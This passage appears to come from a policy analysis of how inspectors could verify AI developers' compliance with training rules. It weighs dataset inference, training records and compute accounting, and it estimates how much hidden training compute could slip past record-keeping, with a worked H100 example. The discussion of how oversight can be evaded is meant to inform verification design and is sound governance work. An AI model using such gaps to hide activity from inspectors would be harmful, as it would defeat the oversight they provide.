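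Neither technique proves compliance, as Singhal concedes, and even that assessment is too optimistic because dataset inference was so often wrong in Zarzecki and colleagues' tests. Training records like those Choi and colleagues propose would be much stronger evidence, at least about most of the data.

But honest records of one run don't reveal another run that the developer has hidden. To check for missing runs, inspectors would have to compare the total work in the records with the work the developer's chips could have done. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the technology to reliably monitor how developers use their chips does not yet exist.

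Better monitoring would make large hidden runs difficult, but small ones could still go undetected. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the developer's records account for 97% of that, the missing 3% is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Llama 3 8B four times. Inspectors could not reasonably treat every gap of that size as evidence of cheating, because chips break down and programs rarely run at a constant speed.
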